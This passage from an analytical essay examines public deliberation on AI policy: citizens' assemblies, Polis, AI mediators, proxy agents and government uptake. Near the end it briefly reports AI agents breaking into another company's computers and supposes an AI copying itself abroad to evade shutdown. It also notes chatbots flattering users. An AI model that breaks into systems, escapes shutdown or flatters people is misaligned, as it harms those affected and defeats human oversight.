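Debate organisers can add some of the briefing and discussion that their events lack. They could send ticket-holders a two-page briefing that speakers from both sides have approved, then seat people at tables of eight and give each table 20 minutes to talk after the opening speeches, or two and a half minutes per person. Each table could then vote on a question, as the Norwegian groups did, and the moderator could put the most popular questions to the speakers. That would stop the most confident people in the hall from choosing the questions, and it would show the speakers what had confused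 many listeners.

Table discussions are riskier when the audience already agrees. At the Munk Debate, 67% supported the motion at the start, so a random table of eight would have had a 4% chance (0.67⁸) of containing nobody who opposed it. At Harvard, where 93% already thought extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, 56% of random tables (0.93⁸) would have had no dissenter, which is close to the situation Sunstein warns about. Careful seating couldn't put a dissenter at every table, because an audience of 200 with Harvard's split would have only 14 dissenters for 25 tables. An organiser who expects such an audience would do better to invite a second speaker who disagrees with the first, and to ask the tables to answer that speaker's best argument.

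## Can online and AI-assisted methods reach more people without losing quality?

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies rarely involve more than a few hundred people, because each participant needs a briefing and several hours of discussion. Open consultations have no such limit, since each extra comment costs almost nothing to collect, but few people comment, and officials often can't show what they did with the answers. Newer methods use software to sort thousands of opinions, to run small-group discussions or, most recently, to stand in for participants.

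### Three governments ask for comments

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, the United States and Colombia consulted the public on AI.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
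| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |

That is about one Australian in 50,000, one Colombian in 700,000 and one American in a million.

All three governments relied mainly on their own websites. Australia did the most beyond that, holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables that drew 549 participants in total. During its consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and the scandal may have made people more willing to comment. American officials announced their call for comments in speeches at Washington think tanks. The call included nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents left most of them unanswered. Colombia's science ministry gave people nine days to respond. It did not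 attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but they found that the final version had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked. Six days before the US comment period ended, Alan Davidson, the official in charge, said that his agency had "listened to concerns". The agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Australia took five months to reply and answered some submissions individually, including one from an anonymous member of the public. It also linked the comments to a new expert group on AI safeguards, which lasted until September 2024.

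Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, although a temporary committee is a modest result. Their summary recommends that governments support AI literacy, monitor public comments consistently, advertise calls for comment widely, hold regular online town halls, try newer methods such as policy hackathons, bring in underrepresented groups, respond to what people say, and give citizens more opportunities to comment. Responding to what people say probably matters most, because advertising a consultation that officials then ignore would only disappoint more people. Across OECD countries, just 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

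A consultation with a low response rate can still find mistakes, since it takes only one person to spot a flaw in a draft law. The low rate is a serious problem if officials then cite the responses as public opinion. The UK government received 409 responses to its consultation on AI regulation. Before the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it heard from hundreds of people and organisations at 24 events. Its summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns readers not to treat the views in it as those of a majority. An opinion article in City AM, *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be*, complained that the only parts open to the general public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

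### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis is open-source software that lets participants post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Participants can't reply to one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that direct replies encourage hostile exchanges. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme has used Polis to inform government decisions, according to Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026).

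Suppose eight people vote on three statements about AI.

| Participant | Halt the training of more powerful models | Rules mostly hold back useful inventions | Make companies report serious AI accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 4 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 5 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
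| 6 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 7 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 8 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, then divides the map into groups. Here, participants 1 to 5 differ from one another on at most one statement, as do participants 6 to 8, but anyone in the first set differs from anyone in the second on at least two. The software therefore finds two groups, without any data on participants' party, age or sex.

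Five of the eight people want to halt training, and five want accident reports, so a simple count ranks the two statements equally. Polis instead estimates each group's rate of agreement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) and multiplies the groups' rates together. Adding 1 and 2 prevents a statement that only two people have seen from getting a perfect score. Halting training scores 6/7 × 1/5 = 0.17, accident reports score 4/7 × 3/5 = 0.34, and the statement against rules scores 1/7 × 4/5 = 0.11. Accident reports rank first because most people in each group support them.

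This makes it harder for a campaign to win by numbers alone. If 100 more people joined and voted exactly like participant 1, support for a halt would rise from 63% to 97% in a simple count, but its Polis score would rise only from 0.17 to 0.20. The same feature gives a small group something close to a veto. It also can't help people who never took part, and a minority of 2% may be too small to show up as a group. Agreement across groups is a good reason to start a law with accident reports, but it does little to show whether people who want a halt are right about the danger.

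### Dialogues with a thousand people

Voting on statements is quick, but participants learn little unless the organiser also briefs them. Konya, Schirch and colleagues combined briefing and voting in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Americans read about an issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on a sample of other people's answers. Software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, turned the answers with the widest support into draft rules, which experts and then a second group of citizens helped revise. A final group of about 1,000 people voted on the revised rules.

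Konya and colleagues did this three times to develop rules on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000, or less than $7 per person. Between 75% and 81% supported the final rules, with at least 70% support in every demographic group they checked. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose platform hosted the dialogues, so an outside test would be useful. The cost was also low because each person gave little time, and participants didn't have to defend their opinions to each other at length.

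Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, applies a similar format worldwide. In 2025 it held six rounds with over 10,000 participants. Its ninth round asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they wanted AI to be used in democracy. The organization reports that 49.7% would most like to make community decisions themselves with an AI that helps them understand the issues, while 3.7% would prefer an AI to decide for them and 8.4% a human. Some would delegate smaller parts of the work to an AI, either to represent their arguments (26.6%) or to attend a meeting in their place (9.5%). Most (65.8%) said AI should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, even if it made more accurate decisions than people.

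The project calls this round a structured dialogue, "not a nationally representative opinion poll". It recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and 67% were under 35. An average of 16 people per country would be too few to represent any of them anyway. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, describes Global Dialogues as "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Its sample may be more varied than those of its rivals, but the project's caveat describes the results more accurately. The 66% majority came from mostly young, paid internet users in 69 countries, so the question is worth asking again with a representative sample.

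### Machines that mediate and moderate

Unlike Polis, an AI mediator writes the statement that people are meant to agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings to pick one draft, which the members criticise and the first model then revises. In a large British study, participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators.

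That result shows that the system is good at writing statements people can accept. It is weaker evidence that people understood one another better, since they exchanged text with a machine. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between software that finds agreement in what people have written, as Polis does, and software that generates the agreement, which may replace the discussion. They also note that models tend to underrepresent minority views in summaries, and that the order of the comments can change the result. Chatbots often flatter their users, and people tend to regard a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

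Weinberg worries that nobody can easily check such a summary. Suppose 10,000 people comment on an AI law and 200 of them raise loss of control, which the model puts under a broad heading such as "safety concerns". An organiser could catch this by reading 300 comments picked at random, since the chance that none of them mentions loss of control is about 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software classified their comments, so that they can object.

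An AI moderator has the more modest job of keeping a conversation between people fair. Stanford University's online platform, built for deliberative polls, puts 8 to 15 people in a video call without a human moderator. Participants join a queue to speak, and the software limits how long each can talk, privately encourages quiet people, and suggests arguments from the briefing that the group has neglected. It flags abusive language for a human supervisor. It doesn't correct false statements, because the lab's human moderators don't either. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, on bullying in virtual reality, had 7,863 participants in 32 countries and 1,736 hours of scheduled discussions, each of which would otherwise have needed a moderator who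 spoke the group's language.

The best evidence on quality comes from a trial in Finland, where researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. Only 266 people used the platform in Finland, so the trial could have missed a modest difference, and similar shifts in opinion don't prove that the discussions were equally good. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, concede that it has no substitute for the coffee breaks and shared meals where participants get to know one another. People who accept an online invitation also drop out more unpredictably, and some have no quiet room at home.

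### Agents that take part for you

Polis and the Stanford platform still take people's time. The newest proposal is to have an AI agent deliberate on a person's behalf, which Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about an AI safety topic and then argues for that person's views in a text discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts and revises the group's policy.

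Anthis and colleagues first tried the method on fictional citizens with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. This is a concern for anyone hoping to learn from such discussions, because real people disagree about AI. The researchers therefore gave the representatives a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

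They measured influence by the overlap between the budget a citizen wanted and the one the group chose. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and got 25% for each would have an overlap of 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80 points. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote more, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with agents running on Anthropic's Claude having the most. A citizen who could afford a better model, or knew to tell the agent to be stubborn, would therefore get more of what they wanted.

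Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans try three methods, each on a different topic. In one they joined the discussion directly, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct participation, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single system. The paper emphasises that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of three satisfaction measures, and the other two give about 58% and 40%.

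Even in "direct" participation, nobody talked to another human being, because the other four members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented citizens. One participant found it hard to keep up with the agents. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among people, which they hadn't experienced. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer being represented in a discussion among AI agents to handing everything to a single AI, but it doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' jury.

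Habermolt is a public website where people can leave such agents running. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins debates on its own at intervals the user sets. Agents write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting rule that compares statements in pairs picks the winner. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the site's builders, analyses 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 debates.

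The agents' opinions were often alike, especially when the agents hadn't first interviewed their users about the topic. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Storing more information about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a subject instead of the user's.

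They also found that statements matching most agents' views tended to be vague, and that statements naming an actor or a deadline lost support. Human committees have the same difficulty. But AI models also acted as the judges in this test, so the results are one set of models' predictions of what another set would support.

### Can a simulated view count as consent?

Consent normally requires that a person knows roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse. An agent's opinion is closer to a prediction of what the person would say, and even a good prediction is not consent. A surgeon still needs a patient's consent even after correctly guessing that the patient would accept the operation.

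Defenders of such agents can reply that people already accept decisions made in their absence. Members of parliament vote on thousands of matters their constituents never hear about, and an agent that has interviewed its user may have far better information about that user's opinions. This is a strong reason not to treat every use of agents as illegitimate. But voters can remove a politician who misrepresents them, and journalists and opponents watch for misrepresentation. Habermolt gives users a similar power. They can correct or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email highlights the action most likely to be wrong. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, 8 had ever revised one, though the rest may have been satisfied or may not have looked.

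When somebody adds a statement after an agent has ranked the others, Habermolt places it in the middle of that agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders. This is a sensible way to keep a website running, but it records a preference that neither the user nor the agent has formed. An official would mislead the public by reporting that 159 citizens had ranked the statements.

Averaging agents' opinions, like averaging a panel's guesses, cancels out errors only if they run in different directions. The agents' opinions in Habermolt were similar, which suggests that their errors run in the same direction. If so, adding agents makes a mistaken average look more certain without correcting it.

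Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds, so an agent that faithfully defends what its user thought beforehand may end up defending a view the user would have dropped. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants who joined the discussion themselves moved an average of 15.4% of their preferred budget from one priority to another. Those represented by agents changed their budgets by 13.9% after seeing what happened, so they still learned something. An organiser could therefore let agents prepare a draft and then ask the people themselves to accept or reject it.

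Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential material that citizens aren't allowed to see, such as a company's private safety tests. This would bring public values into decisions now made without any. Consent would also be hardest here, because people couldn't check their agents' reasons for agreeing. When there is time, randomly chosen citizens who promise confidentiality, as jurors do in some trials, seem a better first choice. Purely invented citizens can't consent to anything, but they are useful for testing the software, which is how Anthis and colleagues used them.

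### Who stays away, and who owns the models

Involving AI can also change who takes part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising opinions or checking facts. The experiment, run in February 2025, randomly varied whether a human or an AI system did the tasks. When AI was involved, people expected a worse discussion and were slightly less willing to join, by 0.30 points on a scale where answers averaged 3.95 (0.15 of a standard deviation). They objected to AI summaries of arguments, which experts regard as AI's most promising use in deliberation, but hardly minded AI fact-checkers.

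The loss of interest was greater among people who saw more risk in AI. It grew by 0.13 for each point by which someone rated AI's risks above the average, so someone two points more worried than average would lose 0.56 points, and someone two points less worried only 0.04. An organiser who advertises an AI-run deliberation on whether AI is dangerous may therefore put off the people most likely to say yes. The organiser should ask about attitudes to AI when inviting people, and balance the group on those as well as on age and education.

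Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people about hypothetical events. People who try an AI mediator may come to like it, as participants in the British study apparently did, but people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried one.

People who distrust AI companies have a further reason to stay away, because the companies supply many of the tools. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and its researchers ran the study of pluralistic agents, in which Google's Gemini represented the 746 participants and wrote the policies. Habermolt's own agents also run on Gemini. The Collective Intelligence Project's partners include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its funders include Google's charitable arm, but also the Future of Life Institute, a critic of the AI industry. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, AI companies can also submit questions for participants to answer.

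None of this shows that a company has tilted a result, and Google has no obvious interest in how invented citizens divide a privacy budget. But companies would have an interest if a government asked a million agents whether to halt the training of more powerful models, and the companies facing the halt had built all the agents. Even an unintended bias in one model could then shift every opinion at once, and the citizens would have trouble noticing because each would see only their own agent.

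An organiser could test for this by running the same interviews through models from several companies, plus one that anyone can download and inspect, and publishing the differences. If the resulting policies disagree, the choice of model has affected the result. A group of people should also go through the same process without AI, for comparison. Older software such as Polis may be enough for many questions. It needs no language model to count votes, and a public library could run it on its own computer.

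## How much influence do public deliberations have, and how much should they have?

A government, company or other body usually decides what to do with the recommendations from a public deliberation, whether citizens work them out together or delegate the task to an AI agent. What that body does with them is called uptake. Uptake on AI has been small so far, though most of the assemblies are recent and laws take years to change.

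### Counting what governments adopt

Supporters of assemblies often cite France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot made 149 proposals. The government carried out roughly 58% of them in full or in part, according to Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens’ assembly needs* (2026), an article on a Northern Irish politics site. Climate Assembly UK, its closest British counterpart, had far less effect. According to the same article, President Macron launched the French convention himself, whereas parliamentary committees commissioned the British one, and the French budget was about ten times as large. Either difference could plausibly explain the gap, but a comparison of two countries can't separate their effects.

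The 58% also needs some care, because "in part" can cover a proposal that ministers trimmed until it changed very little. In early 2021, the French members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Counting adopted proposals can overstate an assembly's influence, because governments adopt some proposals they would have carried out anyway. Suppose an assembly makes 100 proposals and the government adopts 58, of which it had already planned 40. The assembly then changed at most 18 decisions. The count can also understate influence, because a single adopted proposal can matter more than fifty minor ones. Ireland's assembly of 2016–17 recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, which politicians had avoided touching for decades, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

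### Ireland's two calls for an assembly on AI

That history made Ireland a natural place for a national assembly on AI. In December 2025 the Irish parliament's joint committee on AI called for one, the national broadcaster RTÉ reported. It was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* quotes the recommendation, which says the assembly's purpose would be "to facilitate inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics". That wording doesn't specify any decision for the assembly to influence.

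The committee asked again in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action and cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs.

A week later Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister), answered 20 questions together on the government's national digital and AI strategy, published in February (Oireachtas, 2026). He described a proposed forum where the government, trade unions and employers would discuss AI at work. He didn't mention a citizens' assembly, and nobody asked him about one. The deputies who spoke included Malcolm Byrne, who had chaired the committee when it made its first call, and Naoise Ó Cearúil, who became its chair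 the next day. Much of the discussion was about banning social media for children under 16. The government does not appear to have decided since to hold an assembly on AI.

The committee has no power to set up a citizens' assembly. Both houses of parliament must pass a resolution, as Martin explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), and a government with a majority can usually decide whether they do. Even a formal promise may not be enough. The previous government promised four assemblies, but by May 2024 it had completed three and had not begun the one on education, according to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024).

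An Irish government doesn't have to accept what an assembly recommends either. Marc Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education* reproduces an exchange in which a deputy asked the then Taoiseach how to stop assembly reports from being "idly left on a shelf". The Taoiseach replied that governments had carried out many recommendations but didn't have to accept all of them.

### What happened to earlier recommendations

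Ireland had already held a small assembly on AI. On 12 October 2022, 41 people aged 12 to 24 met in Dublin, according to gov.ie's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022*. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* records that they voted for 12 recommendations to Dara Calleary, a junior minister. No official response to the recommendations seems to be on record. Officials may have used some of the ideas, but the delegates would have learned more if officials had rejected the recommendations and explained why.

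In autumn 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss "democratic resilience" over three weekends. In November they submitted 23 recommendations. AI was one topic among several, alongside safe social media, citizenship education and preparation for crises, The Brussels Times reports. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work, a promise it could keep without adopting any of them.

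The European Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies* uses the same word for its panels in general. It is too early to judge the uptake of the panel's recommendations, because it finished in November. *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, from Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, lists the project as running until November 2027, so there may be some follow-up. The most useful follow-up would be a public list that marks each of the 23 recommendations as accepted, changed or rejected, with the reason.

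Taiwan has a better claim to have turned the proposals of an assembly on AI into law. In 2024 its digital ministry, then headed by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. It then selected 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten. Tang recalls that an idea went forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose who pays for an advertisement. The ministry had called the assembly because it already wanted to act, so the citizens probably influenced the choice of measures more than the decision to legislate. Tang adds that the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk, but Tang started the programme, so an outside check on that claim would help.

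AI companies have made less use of what they heard. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and tested a model based on them. According to Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model. Yet in January 2026 a small team inside Anthropic wrote the new "constitution" for Claude, the company's AI model, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it led to far less than a company of OpenAI's reach could do.

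Rose (2026), a former Meta employee who worked on the company's forums with Stanford, gives a similar account in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writing that many early experiments were seen as "nice to have" and were easily kept apart from the main decisions. Landemore and Rose both want more public participation, which may make them hard to satisfy. But Anthropic did write its next constitution without a similar public consultation, even though its experiment had encouraging results.

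### A place at the United Nations

Campaigners have also tried to bring citizens into international talks. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the AI summit in Paris that February included very few public voices. The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance.

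The campaign had its chance in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. Finlay describes the Dialogue as the way to turn the UN scientific panel's evidence into direction for policymakers. The campaign launched a white paper and took part in events around the meeting, but does not appear to have obtained a formal track. On 31 July it was still recommending practical steps towards one at the next Dialogue. By September it was holding workshops on a toolkit for people who want to run assemblies in their own communities.

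This is a modest result, although the campaign was seeking a role in a meeting that had never been held before. Even a formal track would have given citizens only access to a discussion among governments, not a vote on what any government did next. Some supporters also have a professional interest in the outcome. Missions Publiques, for example, backs the campaign and helped organise the European panel for the Commission. Such firms know how to run assemblies and would gain business if the UN wanted more of them.

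### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the United States Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators deliberated with technology executives and other guests. The forums were closed to reporters and the public. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), the Senate has released no comprehensive record of them. The report that followed emphasised funding for AI and offered little on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed.

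Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the closed format in 2023, think it contributed to the failure because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. They may be right, but Congress has held many open hearings on privacy without passing a general privacy law.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Senators can admit in private that they don't know how a language model works, and can change position without a clip of the old one appearing on the news. Members of the Swiss assembly agreed to confidentiality for similar reasons. But the Swiss organisers then published an account of the whole process, which gives outsiders a basis for criticism that they don't have with the forums.

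American voters have since had more direct ways to influence policy. In exit polls from the 2026 midterm elections, which Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. A ballot measure can have legal force that an assembly's report lacks, but voters don't have to hear the other side first. A vote on a nearby data centre is also weak evidence of how people judge the risk of losing control of AI.

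### A witness that rivals would believe

The most ambitious proposal is the global citizens' assembly, described earlier, that would help slow AI down. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang suggested choosing citizens at random to help govern AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the pace of development, soon after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement of AI models and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems.

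Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among the companies' leaders isn't enough to stop the race between them. That race is part of a larger one between Washington and Beijing, and American companies oppose binding rules on the grounds that China would win. They treat both races as stag hunts, in which players stop cooperating only because they fear others will, and the assembly would serve as a witness that all sides believe.

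All this assumes that no company or government would rather win the AI race than be safe along with its rivals. Public statements don't settle this, because a chief executive who intends to race also benefits from praising restraint. But more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international slowdown, which is better evidence that at least some people inside the companies want one.

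Even players who want to cooperate may find it hard when there are many of them. In the earlier example, a company would slow down if it saw more than a 30% chance that its rivals would too. If it has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can ruin the effort, it must think each one about 79% likely to slow down, because 0.79⁵ is roughly 0.3.

A witness can supply the missing confidence, but only if it rarely gives false reassurance. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that all its rivals are holding back. A witness then reports that they are. If the witness would report this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the company's estimate should rise to

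(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%,

and it slows down. If the witness gives false reassurance 60% of the time, the same report raises the estimate only to 27%, and the company carries on racing.

A witness may give false reassurance because somebody has bribed, threatened or fooled it. Choosing people by lottery offers some protection against bribery, since nobody knows in advance whom to bribe, but none against deception. Two hundred randomly chosen people are no better than engineers at finding a hidden data centre, so they would have to rely on the engineers.

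The technical means of verification are also incomplete. Amodei and others signed a declaration, "Pacing the Frontier", which Tang quotes in archive.tw's *Civic Wave* (2026). The signatories ask the American government to support developing "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, so these tools presumably don't exist yet.

A citizens' assembly might be more useful for choosing the evaluators or setting the risk thresholds they apply, which depend partly on values. Landemore and Tang object that companies do both.

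It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments would both trust such an assembly. If organisers drew 200 members in proportion to the world's population, about 34 would come from China and 8 from the United States. American politicians would object to those numbers. Giving the two countries the same number of places would make the assembly less representative of humanity, and its authority is supposed to come from being representative. Members' governments could also punish them afterwards for what they had said.

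A possible alternative is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose professional inspectors check whether countries are keeping to nuclear agreements. A similar agency for AI might reassure rival governments better than an assembly of people picked by lot could. But somebody would still have to set the limits, and Landemore and Tang can fairly reply that governments and companies shouldn't do this alone.

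### How advice could acquire force

An assembly can't fine a company or cut off its electricity. In the August essay, Landemore compares a citizen-written constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. But Landemore concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily. Influence that builds over decades would also come late for anyone who fears an AI catastrophe in the next few years.

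Landemore therefore adds quicker penalties. Those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips and computing power. These losses would hurt, but governments and suppliers would have to impose them. The United States has more influence over the supply of advanced chips than almost any other country, so the plan depends heavily on one of the governments it is meant to restrain.

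Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool drawn from AI companies and others, and federal purchasing would give companies a reason to follow them. That might work on a company that wants government contracts. But the council would only choose among documents that others had written about how a model should behave, not decide whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

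The Irish abortion case suggests a simpler method for a single country. The assembly had no power of its own, but parliament took up its recommendation and put the matter to a referendum. Before an AI assembly met, a government could promise that parliament would vote on the assembly's main recommendations within six months. This requires no new institution and leaves the decision with people voters can remove. Two rival governments could each make the promise on condition that the other did the same, but they would still need a way to check that neither was cheating.

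### Which tasks suit citizens

How much influence citizens should have depends on what they are deciding. The essay mentioned earlier, from an effective altruist forum, divides AI governance into four tasks. An incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, can illustrate them.

| Task | Question after a break-in | Role for an assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
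| Articulating values | How much risk of this kind should society accept for faster progress? | A leading one, because the question is about common purposes and who bears the burdens |
| Diagnosing an incident | How did the agents get out? | None in the investigation itself |
| Responding to an emergency | Should officials shut the system down tonight? | Setting limits beforehand on what officials may do |
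| Reviewing conduct | Did the company and the officials act legitimately? | A leading one, because citizens can compare conduct with agreed rules |

Landemore and Tang's assembly would have to take on both tasks. Setting the acceptable level of risk belongs to the first, but confirming that a rival has really stopped training a model is much closer to diagnosis, which the essay assigns to specialists. On this view, citizens should help decide what the evaluators check for but should not do the checking themselves.

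In practice, investigating an incident and judging the company's conduct overlap. Reviewers can't judge whether a company behaved properly without knowing what happened, so they would depend on the investigators' account. Jurors in criminal trials face the same problem with forensic evidence, and courts let each side question the expert. An assembly reviewing an AI incident would likewise need the right to question investigators, and access to investigators the company hadn't chosen.

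Limits set in advance can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose an assembly allows officials to shut down an AI system for 72 hours, after which they need a court's permission. This seems a sensible check on officials, but 72 hours would be too short if the AI had copied itself to computers abroad and investigators needed longer to find the copies. Citizens would have to revise the rule as investigators learned more. They might also want an exception for extreme cases, with a review afterwards to stop officials from abusing it.

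### Lending cover to decisions already made

Critics fear that governments will use an assembly to make a decision they have already made look democratic. Slugger O'Toole raises this objection to an Irish bill, since defeated, that would have created an assembly on unification with Northern Ireland. The bill's purpose was to plan for unification, so people who opposed unification had good reason to stay away from the assembly. An assembly on how a country can best seize the opportunities of AI would have a similar bias, and opponents of more powerful AI might refuse to join.

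Timing can also limit a deliberation's influence. An Irish assembly on AI would now meet after the government had published a strategy with 90 deliverables, intended to make the country a global hub for applied AI by 2030. Members could still criticise the strategy, but officials would already be carrying it out. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that digital platforms, too, can produce plenty of engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to act.

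Supporters reply that a good procedure makes this kind of abuse difficult. The sponsor can promise before the lottery to answer every recommendation by a fixed date, include the option of not building something in the question, and let members report that the question was the wrong one. These safeguards are strong, and a sponsor who refuses all of them probably doesn't intend to listen. Without them, the critics have the better case, because the citizens' participation lends credibility to whatever the sponsor does next.

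### Members whom nobody elected

Voters can't remove the members of an assembly. If a tax they recommend ruins a small software firm, the members will have gone back to their ordinary lives. The usual answer is that members only advise, while elected politicians decide and take the blame. Members also don't need campaign donations or a party's approval, so in some respects they are freer than politicians to follow the evidence.

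This defence weakens as an assembly gains power. An advisory group of 40 needs little accountability beyond an open process, but a body that could halt the training of AI models around the world would need a great deal. No one has explained how the people affected could overrule or replace such a body. Reformers who want assemblies to have binding powers therefore can't rely on this defence, which is the best answer to the objection.

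Another concern is that most assemblies dissolve after their last meeting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on deliberation and selection by lottery, and should pay more attention to enduring publics. A trade union that loses an argument with ministers, for example, can return the following year with the same members and better evidence.

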